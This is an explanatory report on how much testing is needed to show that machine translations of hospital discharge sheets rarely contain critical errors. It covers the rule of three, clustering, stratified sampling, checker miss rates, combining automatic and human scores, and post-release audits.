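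To show that the translation gap between Tigrinya and Spanish, for example, had closed, researchers would machine-translate the same discharge sheets into both languages and have bilingual clinicians count the critical errors. They should mix in professional translations in both languages, because the Tigrinya judges might be stricter or more lenient than the Spanish ones. The gap would be closed if the machine's Tigrinya error rate were no more than a small, preset margin above its Spanish rate, with enough sheets to rule out a larger difference.

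Researchers could test for the measurement gap by planting the same dangerous errors in checked Spanish and Tigrinya translations, and adding real errors from current systems. An evaluator would pass if it caught about as many errors in Tigrinya as in Spanish, with no more false alarms.

This work need not be very expensive. Li and colleagues paid each annotator about $590 for 3,300 ratings, and $700 for 1,500 reference translations. At those rates, two annotators and a set of references cost about $1,900 per language. Clinicians would charge more, and some languages have very few people who could do the job, but for many languages, a single hospital system could afford to collect the missing evidence.

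## How much testing it takes to show that a serious error is rare

A hospital can show that a system makes critical errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sentences by having slightly fewer than 3,300 sentences checked, provided the checker finds no critical errors. Checking 3,300 sentences costs about $590 at the rates Li and colleagues paid for African languages. The number of sentences needed rises quickly if the checker finds errors or misses some, or if errors come in clusters.

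### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a critical error in a share p of segments, and that errors occur independently. The chance that n randomly chosen segments contain no critical error is

(1 − p)^n

After a clean test, an evaluator can rule out any value of p that would have made a clean result unlikely. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance, so the highest plausible p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

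p ≈ 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests in six months. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

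If a hospital checks 100 translated discharge sheets and finds no serious errors, the true rate of sheets with a serious error could still be as high as about 3%. This estimate uses the rule of three: when no errors are found, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases checked. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000 segments, the hospital needs about 3,000 segments without a serious error. The rule is accurate only above about 30 cases, and the exact formula is better for smaller samples. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, translators saw no potential harm in ChatGPT-4's 12 sheets, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

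The limit applies separately to each group that matters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, applies it to patients of each age and sex. In translation, the groups are languages, so a hospital that finds no serious errors in 3,000 segments spread evenly over ten languages can rule out only rates above 1% in each language.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system that makes a critical error in 1 of 10,000 segments, a tenth of the maximum allowed rate, will still fail a 3,000-segment test 26% of the time. The hospital could instead check 6,300 segments and allow up to two errors. That gives the same protection against a bad system, and the good system fails only 3% of the time. Factories face the same trade-off when they inspect a sample from a large batch, and Lommel and colleagues point out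 that the international standard for such inspections has 94 pages of tables.

They also recommend more than 200 sentences for a stable overall quality score. That may be enough for the score, but finding no critical errors in 200 sentences only rules out critical error rates above 1.5%.

### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two rare error rates takes more data than showing that one of them is low. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each system needs about

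n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

segments. If one system makes critical errors in 1% of segments and the other in 0.5%, n is about 4,700. The evaluator would then expect 47 errors from the first system and 23 from the second. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, each system needs about 47,000 segments, because the number of errors drives the comparison and there are now a tenth as many per segment.

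Testing both systems on the same sentences can reduce the number needed, but only if the systems tend to fail on the same ones. If the worse system makes a serious error on every sentence where the better one does, about 1,600 sentences are enough to distinguish a serious-error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Using the same sentences barely reduces the number needed if the two systems' errors never coincide.

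### From segments to whole documents

Patients take home whole sheets, and a longer sheet has more chances to go wrong. If each of k segments independently has a chance p of a critical error, the chance that the document contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1 error per 1,000 sentences, a ten-sentence discharge sheet has a 1% risk and a fifty-sentence leaflet has a 4.9% risk.

Martos and colleagues reported error rates for both sections and whole instructions, so their trial can be used to check the formula. Their 34 instructions had 148 sections, an average of 4.35 each. The table compares the formula's predictions with what the graders found.

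| | Sections with an impactful error | Instructions, predicted | Instructions, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 27% | 23.5% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | over 99% | 97% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 27% | 12% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 62% | 59% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 48% | 38% |
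| Somali, professional | 13% | 45% | 32% |

The prediction is too high in all eight rows, partly because the instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words and the formula treats them all as average length. This overstates the risk, but the effect is fairly small. With a 7% section rate, a two-section document and an eight-section document have an average risk of 29%, compared with 30% for two five-section documents.

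Clustering probably explains the rest. A document with many unusual terms or a tired translator can have several errors while others have none. All ten faulty sections in the professional Spanish translations were in four documents. If either all or none of each document's sections were faulty, the document rate would equal the section rate. The formula therefore gives a useful worst case for documents of equal length, unless errors are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

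### What clustering does to a test

When errors cluster in a few sheets, fewer patients get a faulty one, but a test that finds no errors is less convincing. Ten sentences from one sheet are weaker evidence than ten from different sheets, because sentences in the same sheet tend to be right or wrong together. Lommel and colleagues note that statistical sampling assumes errors are independent and evenly spread, and that neither is true of real texts.

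If a test includes m segments from each document, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two segments of the same document, the n segments are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten-sentence sheets and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The hospital would need about 5,700 clean sentences instead of 3,000.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, and nobody can estimate it from a test with hardly any errors. Counting sheets instead of sentences avoids the problem. If 3,000 randomly chosen sheets contain no critical error, then probably fewer than 1 in 1,000 sheets have one, however the errors cluster within them. The share of sheets with a critical error is also the figure that matters to patients. But 3,000 ten-sentence sheets contain 30,000 sentences, which would take 1,000 hours to check at two minutes each.

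### Why heavy weights make scores noisy

A severity-weighted score still depends on the few serious errors that happen to appear in the test. If System A loses one warning per hundred sheets on average and makes no other errors, a critical weight of 100 gives it an expected loss of 1 point per sheet. A hospital that tests 100 sheets has a 37% chance of seeing no lost warning, a 37% chance of seeing one and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. System A's measured loss could therefore easily be 0, 1 or 2 points per sheet, while System B loses about 8 points in every test for its eight awkward sentences.

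Giving rare, critical errors more weight makes the score depend more on them, but doesn't make their rate any easier to measure. The relative uncertainty in that rate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of errors. To know the rate to within about 20%, an evaluator needs to find around 100 critical errors, which means checking about 100,000 segments if there is 1 error per 1,000. Evaluators should therefore report the number of critical errors beside any weighted score, so readers can judge how reliable the score is.

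Cautious estimates can backfire, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. One such estimate is the upper limit from the rule of three, when it is put into the expected-loss formula. Suppose a new system made no critical errors in 300 segments, for an upper limit of 1%, and the old one made 30 in 10,000, for an upper limit of about 0.4%. A hospital that compared the upper limits would keep the old system, even though the new one might be much safer and has only had less testing.

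The paper's advice, "it is better to be candid than conservative", means combining the test with whatever else is known. If experience with similar systems suggests a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator gives that experience the same weight as 1,000 tested segments, then 3,000 clean segments lower the estimate to about 1 in 4,000. The starting rate is the weak point, because a vendor has an incentive to choose a low one and experience with Spanish translation is a poor guide to Somali.

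### Sampling more from risky content

Most sentences on a discharge sheet can't hurt anyone, so checking them at random wastes effort. An evaluator can instead check a larger share of the sentences with doses, negations or allergies, then weight the results back to their true proportions:

overall rate = (share of risky sentences × their error rate) + (share of other sentences × their error rate)

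Suppose 10% of sentences are risky, and 0.9% of those have a critical error, compared with 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 sentences would contain about three critical errors. A sample of 1,500 risky sentences and 1,500 others would contain about 14, and would estimate the overall rate as precisely as a random sample of 8,700.

The amount of testing saved depends on the accuracy of the guess about where errors are. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) ranked 46,479 machine translations of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English by a risk score that needed no reference translation. A panel of three language models then judged the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five lower-risk groups. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the riskiest group and between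 1.4% and 4.6% of each of the other groups.

After reweighting, the estimated rate of major errors was 2.9%, with a plausible range of 2.3% to 3.5%. The sample's raw rate of 6.9% overstated this more than twofold. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have given almost exactly the same range, so the targeting didn't make the overall estimate more precise. But it found 207 major errors where a random sample would have found about 88, and the extra examples are useful for studying what goes wrong. Metzger's figures also imply that about 90% of the major errors were outside the riskiest 500, because that group was only 1% of the collection.

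Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows the true proportion of each type of sentence and gives every sentence some chance of selection. It is also better for estimating an error rate than for showing that the rate is below a limit. In the hospital example, finding no serious errors in 1,500 ordinary sentences is still consistent with an error rate of 0.2% among such sentences. Because ordinary sentences make up 90% of the text, they alone could push the overall rate to 0.18%, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). The hospital must either check more ordinary sentences or argue that errors in them rarely cause harm.

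### Errors that the checkers miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, suggests asking anyone who reports no harmful events how thoroughly they searched, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of cases but assumes that the search missed nothing.

A seeded test set, with known errors planted among the translations, can measure how thorough the search was. If the checkers find a share r of them, a clean test of n segments supports a limit of only

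3 / (n × r)

In the Russian study by Popov and colleagues, one professional translator found about 65% of the serious errors that two others had marked. If the hospital's checkers detect errors at the same rate, they need to check about 4,600 segments and find no serious errors to show that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful for omissions planted in a hurry. The share r is also uncertain. If checkers find 80 of 100 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

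### Combining many automatic scores with a few human ones

Automatic scores are cheap but biased, and human scores are sound but scarce. In August 2026, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, proposed combining them in what they call prediction-powered evaluation. People score a small sample of both systems' translations, and a metric scores those and a much larger set. To estimate how much better one system is than the other, the evaluator computes

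estimate = λ × (average metric difference on the large set) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the small set

The second part corrects the metric's bias using the segments that have both kinds of score. λ controls how much influence the metric has, and at 0 only the human scores count. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is poor, as long as both sets are random samples of the same kind of text. With the best λ and a large automatic set, the number of human scores needed falls by a fraction approximately equal to the squared correlation between the human and metric differences.

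On six sets of WMT data, the best metric for each would have saved only 9% to 19% of the human scoring. The correction is still worth having, because intervals based only on an LLM judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. In simulations with only 20 human-scored segments, the standard test gave false positives up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from many random reshufflings of the data, kept the rate close to 5%.

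Gao and colleagues estimated differences in average scores. The method would probably save much less human checking if it were used to estimate the rate of a rare error. Consider a detector that catches 80% of critical errors and wrongly flags 10% of other segments. If 2% of segments have a critical error, the squared correlation between the detector's flags and the real errors is 0.095, which means about 10% less human checking. If only 0.1% do, the squared correlation falls to 0.005, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. If the human-checked sample contains no critical errors, it also can't be used to estimate how often the detector misses them.

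The same detector is more useful for choosing which sentences people check. At the 0.1% rate, the flagged tenth of the text would contain 80% of the critical errors. People could roughly halve their work by sampling that tenth more heavily while still checking many unflagged sentences.

### Repeated mistakes and new versions

The n in the rule of three must count different texts, because a system usually makes the same mistakes each time it translates the same sheet. Testing a system on 3,000 copies of one sheet would reveal very little about it.

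Martos and colleagues sampled 34 instructions, 27 of which came entirely from templates, and avoided sampling the same template twice. This made their evidence more varied, but it also gave a template used for thousands of families the same weight as a note written for one. A hospital that wants to know how many patients are at risk should weight each text by how often staff hand it out. It doesn't need to estimate the error rate for its most common templates if a translator has already approved every sentence in them.

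After an update, 3,000 clean segments from the old version are no longer a sample of what patients will receive, because the new version may fix old errors and introduce others. The hospital can reduce the work of retesting by running the same originals through the new version and comparing the results. If 2,700 translations are unchanged, the earlier verdicts on them still hold, and people only have to check the other 300.

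That shortcut fails if the vendor has seen the test or used its results to fix the system, because the system would then do better on those sentences than on new ones. The hospital should keep the test texts secret and replace some of them each time. It should also require the vendor to announce updates or let the hospital stay on a fixed version.

### Monitoring after release

Once the system is in use, the hospital can check a steady supply of real translations. Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a drug's side effect is. Translation errors are even harder to report, because a patient who never saw the ibuprofen warning doesn't know it was left out.

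A random audit is better. If a bilingual reviewer checks 250 sheets a month and finds nothing wrong, the hospital will have 3,000 clean sheets after a year, assuming the version hasn't changed. The audit can also catch a sudden deterioration. If an update raised the rate of faulty sheets to 1 in 100, a month's sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be only 22%, so the hospital should also rerun a fixed set of critical sentences every week and have software flag any change in the output.

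Tracking harm to patients requires a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a similar number of patients who had not received it. Patients on blood thinners also sometimes bleed after reading an accurate discharge sheet. A hospital that counts bleeds therefore needs to know how many occur among similar patients with professional translations, or with none.

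### What a defensible claim would state

"99.9% accurate" is not a safety claim, because it leaves out what counts as an error, who looked for errors and in which texts. A hospital could defend something like this:

"We randomly sampled 3,000 different discharge sheets from those we issued this year and used version 4.1 to translate them from English into Spanish. Bilingual reviewers, who caught 90% of planted errors, found no error that could change treatment or follow-up. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1.1 in 1,000 such translations contain an error of this kind."

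The figure of 1.1 comes from 3 / (3,000 × 0.9). The claim doesn't cover Vietnamese, consent forms or version 4.2. It also depends on the 90% being exact, so a careful hospital would report how many errors it planted.

The hospital should choose the number of sheets beforehand and disclose every test it ran. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 sheets has about a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of 3,000, but a vendor that runs ten such tests has a 40% chance of getting at least one error-free result to publish. If the reviewers had found two faulty sheets, the hospital could still correct them and honestly report a limit of about 2.3 in 1,000.
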